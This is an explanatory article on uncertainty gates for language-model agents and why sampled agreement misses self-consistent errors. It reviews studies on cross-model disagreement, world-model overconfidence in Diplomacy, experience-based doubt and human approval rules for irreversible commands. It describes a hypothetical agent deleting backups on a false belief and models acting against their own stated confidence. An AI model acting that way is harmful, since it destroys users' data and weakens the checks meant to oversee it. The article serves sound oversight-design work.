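Suppose an agent has to free space on a server, and its model has learned that the command "prune" removes only temporary copies. On this server, it also removes backups. All ten sampled actions are "prune". Some samples compare the command to deleting files by hand and others estimate how much space it will free, but all rely on the same false assumption. The software then samples ten outcome predictions, and in all ten, only temporary copies disappear, so action disagreement and outcome disagreement are both zero.

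Sampling randomness varies the words a model writes but doesn't change what it learned in training. Resampling reveals a gap in the model's knowledge only when the gap leaves several answers with a reasonable chance of being sampled. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.97, ten samples will all give that answer 74% of the time, and a hundred samples will only estimate the 0.97 more precisely.

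### How often models repeat their errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes answering science and trivia questions. For each question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, so repeated sampling can't catch a larger share of their errors.

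Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate right answers from each type of error. The table gives the range of AUROC values (0.5 is chance) across four models and both question sets.

| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
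| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy has low values because the researchers selected errors without any disagreement, and a score that measures disagreement can't rank those above right answers, some of which do vary. The other rows are more informative. Word probabilities slightly outperformed sampling in ReDAct's test on household steps, but on these errors they were also close to guessing.

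In Mehta's HotpotQA experiments, the majority answer was wrong on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, even though the agent's ten runs on each of those questions followed at most two different action sequences. These cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's, so repetition exposed a smaller share of the more consistent model's mistakes. Mehta attributes these errors to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a bad path. The shares are approximate because runs with similar actions can still end in different answers, and because about 30% of the consistent errors on the hardest questions were right answers that the grading rejected over small differences in a name.

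Reasoning before answering also makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing anything else about it. Each version answered every problem eight times. Let n be the number of wrong answers to a problem and nₐ the number that give one particular wrong answer. The chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same is

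C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If six of the eight answers are wrong, four giving one value and two another, C is (12 + 2) / 30 = 0.47. Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons, across both model sizes and five question sets, with a median increase of 0.13. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The pattern also held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

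Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model is therefore wrong less often, but its samples are more likely to agree when it is wrong. Althoubi also found that, with the smaller model, a high probability for the words of the answer was a sign of a correct answer when reasoning was off and of a wrong one when it was on. A designer who gates on word probabilities would have to test the score again after switching modes. All the test problems have one correct answer, so the size of the effect on next actions is unknown.

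### One model that proposes and predicts

An agent often uses the same model to choose actions and to predict their outcomes, so one mistake can affect both the choice and the check. In the "prune" example, the same false belief leads the model to propose the command and to predict a harmless result, so the ten predictions add almost no evidence to the ten proposals. Suppose a model is wrong about what 10% of commands do. If a separate world model is also wrong about 10% of commands, and its errors are independent, both are wrong about 1%. If the same model does both jobs, the choice and the check can both be wrong for up to 10% of commands.

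Asking the model to predict a command's outcome can still help when every sampled action agrees. The question can bring up knowledge the model didn't use when it chose the command, so the sampled predictions can disagree. This doesn't help if the model never learned the relevant fact or learned it wrongly.

Choosing by predicted outcome makes shared errors worse, because it favours the actions that the model overrates. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the model's errors in valuing them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the action that looks best will look about 1.5 better than it is, or about 2.1 better if there are 32 actions. If the model makes the same error about an action every time, its predictions for that action agree, and outcome disagreement doesn't detect the error.

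### Plans that work only inside the model

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured how far predicted success can differ from real success. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders that take effect together. A language model acted as the world model, predicting the next board, while a separate program, DipNet, chose the orders for the agent and its six opponents. The experiment therefore did not test one model in both roles, but it shows what happens when an agent relies on predictions that lack essential information.

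The world model received either every player's orders or only the agent's. From each of 500 starting boards, DipNet played the game once in the real game engine and once inside the language model. The researchers then replayed the agent's orders from the imagined game in the engine, where the opponents responded to the real board. A game counted as a success if, after ten phases, the agent had at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) as it started with. When DipNet played directly in the engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of games.

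| World model | Orders it received | Success inside the model | Same orders replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | agent's only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | agent's only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | agent's only | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | every player's | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | every player's | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | every player's | 18.2% | 34.2% |

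Every model greatly overestimated how well the plans would work when given only the agent's orders. When the models were given every player's orders, the overestimate shrank to five points for Qwen3-8B and disappeared for the two GPT-6 models. The plans' success rate in GPT-6-Luna's simulations was low partly because the model often produced invalid boards, which counted as failures.

The replayed plans may look worse than they would in practice. The agent's orders were fixed in advance, so it couldn't react when the real board differed from the imagined one. An agent that looks at the real board after every phase would probably lose less.

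A second experiment let the agent do that. In each movement phase, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders, and a world model, Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on 320,000 recorded transitions, predicted the board after each set. The agent executed the set predicted to leave it with the most supply centres, with a small bonus for surviving units. When the world model also received the opponents' actual orders, choosing among ten candidates worked nearly as well as choosing with the engine. When it received only the agent's orders, as it would in a real game, where opponents' orders are secret, adding candidates gained almost nothing. The predicted gain of the chosen set kept rising with the number of candidates but the real gain did not, as expected when an agent picks actions whose value the model overestimates.

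Ni and colleagues recommend planning with a distribution over the other players' actions instead of a single prediction. They made only one prediction per candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether outcome disagreement would have signaled the agent's error. Sampled predictions would differ, and could trigger a gate, if the model generated different opposing orders in each sample, but they would agree if it generated the same weak opposition every time.

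### Doubt based on experience

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that uncertainty calculated from predictions is the wrong quantity to measure in unfamiliar situations. A world model can make a sharp prediction about a situation and action it has never seen together. The agent needs a measure of how much experience supports that prediction, and the spread of predictions doesn't provide one.

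Their system, LucidWM, is not a language-model agent. It is a modification for world models that learn from camera images or sensor readings in games and simulated control tasks. These models describe the next state with variables that each take one of K classes. LucidWM makes the model output an amount of evidence for each class. If S is the total evidence and W a small constant, the doubt is

u = W / (W + S)

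and the predicted probability of a class is

p = (1 − u) × p̂ + u / K

where p̂ is that class's share of the evidence. With W = 2, a total of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01 and a total of 2 gives a doubt of 0.5, even if all the evidence favours the same class in both cases. The usual design fixes u at 0.01 everywhere, which treats every situation as equally familiar. During training, LucidWM adds a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero, so evidence stays high only where recorded experience supports it. When the agent imagines several steps ahead, the software multiplies the trust in each step, which is roughly 1 − u. Five steps with a trust of 0.9 leave 0.59 for the whole plan.

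Wen and colleagues trained agents in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room and tested how well different scores separated views of it from views of familiar rooms. Across four world-model designs, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.96 for LucidWM's doubt score, 0.31 to 0.75 for the entropy of the prediction, and 0.21 to 0.41 for the variation among three samples from one model, which is the closest counterpart to outcome disagreement. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze. The room had familiar walls in an unfamiliar layout, so the models predicted it confidently. Variation among three separately trained copies of one design did no better, at 0.21, since all of them had learned from the same maze.

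A designer can't add this kind of doubt to a language model through a provider's interface, because it requires changing how the model learns. A rough substitute would be to log the commands the agent has already run in this environment and treat any new command as doubtful, even when the samples agree. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity is worth measuring separately, but they don't show that such a log would work.

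In another test, the agent entered a dead end that had been repainted after training. It reached the goal in 190 steps with a rule that turned it around whenever its doubt stayed high for three frames, and in 362 steps without the rule. This compares a single pair of runs with the same weights and random seed. In a larger test in the survival game Crafter, choosing among imagined futures by trust reduced deaths only from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

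### Low confidence that the agent doesn't act on

An accurate score doesn't help if the agent ignores it, and language models often act against their own confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured how confident seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were in an answer or forecast, then put each model in a situation where it should act on that confidence.

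In one experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events and then bet on them at given market odds. Most models could calculate a sensible bet on a fair coin. On real forecasting questions, though, the models followed their own estimates in choosing a side at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own estimates in most cases. In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. A consistent model would search more when its confidence was low. Lower confidence usually went with more searching, but the relationship was moderate, and for some models it was close to zero.

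Better calibration didn't reliably go with greater consistency. The average correlation between the two was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task accuracy. Pal and colleagues accept that this may be because the methods for measuring confidence don't capture what drives the model's choices. The models are also now at least one generation old.

These results matter for where a designer puts the gate. If the software writes "outcome disagreement is 0.9, ask the user when it is above 0.5" into the prompt, the model still decides whether to ask. In another experiment by Pal and colleagues, users challenged the models' answers. Telling three of the models to defend confident answers and be flexible about others raised their consistency by only 0.06 or 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. A gate outside the model is more dependable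 because the software holds back the command until the check has passed. But it can't correct the score, so if all samples agree on "prune", the software will run it.

### Remedies for shared errors

#### Samples from different models

Different models often make different mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a score with three parts:

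own spread = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total spread = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the other models

cross-model disagreement = total spread − own spread

In the "prune" example, the agent's own spread is 0. If two of four other models predict that the backups will disappear, the average similarity is about 0.5, so the cross-model disagreement is also about 0.5.

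Hamidieh and colleagues tested five small models on ten tasks, including question answering and translation. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, so the number of samples was the same. The total spread identified wrong answers better than one model's own spread did. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest own spread, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Repeatedly sampling one model misses these wrong answers.

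The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test agents, but this result suggests using different models to predict outcomes rather than to propose next actions. A command usually has one real result on a given server, while different models may reasonably prefer different next steps.

Tan and colleagues detect self-consistent errors with the help of a second model, which processes the first model's answer only once. They trained a small classifier on the second model's internal state during that pass and combined it with a classifier for the first model. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93, and a larger second model from a different family helped most. The method requires labelled examples and access to the second model's internal state.

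Agreement between two models is better evidence than agreement among one model's samples, but it isn't proof. Models that learned from the same text can share a false belief, as the three copies in the maze shared a blind spot. A second model also has to read the agent's whole history at full price, without the discount the first model gets for text it has already processed.

#### Evidence from the environment

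Looking at the server can correct a false belief that all the models share. Ni and colleagues show how much observation can help in the game Diplomacy, where the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted five phases in a row from only the agent's orders. At the fifth phase, its F1 score for placing units correctly (maximum 100) was 55.4 when it built on its own predictions and 86.5 when it received the real board before each phase.

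The agent on the server could likewise list the files that "prune" would remove before running it. A disagreement gate wouldn't trigger this check, because both signals are zero. The software therefore has to require it for certain types of command.

The agent also has to use what it observes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a paper on small agents that repeat failed calls, describes a run in which Qwen2.5-0.5B tried to write a file, received an error and then made exactly the same call four more times. Larger models may do this less, and software can easily block a call identical to one that has just failed.

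#### Fixed rules for irreversible actions

A fixed rule depends on the type of action instead of a score. For example, the software can require a person to approve every backup deletion or every payment above a certain amount, or it can deny the agent permission for these actions altogether. Such a rule also stops mistakes that every sample and every model agrees on, but it interrupts every correct action of that type.

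By Chow's rule, asking is worthwhile even when the samples agree if the chance that the agreed action is wrong, multiplied by the loss from a mistake, is greater than the loss from asking.

Mehta's agents were still wrong on 14% to 18% of the questions on which their runs were most consistent. If the chance of error is 15% and the penalty for asking the user is 2 units, the software should ask whenever the penalty for a mistake is more than about 13 units, however well its samples agree. The error rate for commands on a server could be very different, so a designer should estimate it from tasks with known results.

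The calculation assumes that the person notices the mistake. If the approval request contains only the agent's summary, the person will read that "prune" removes temporary copies and may well approve the request. The request should instead show the list of files that the server reports.
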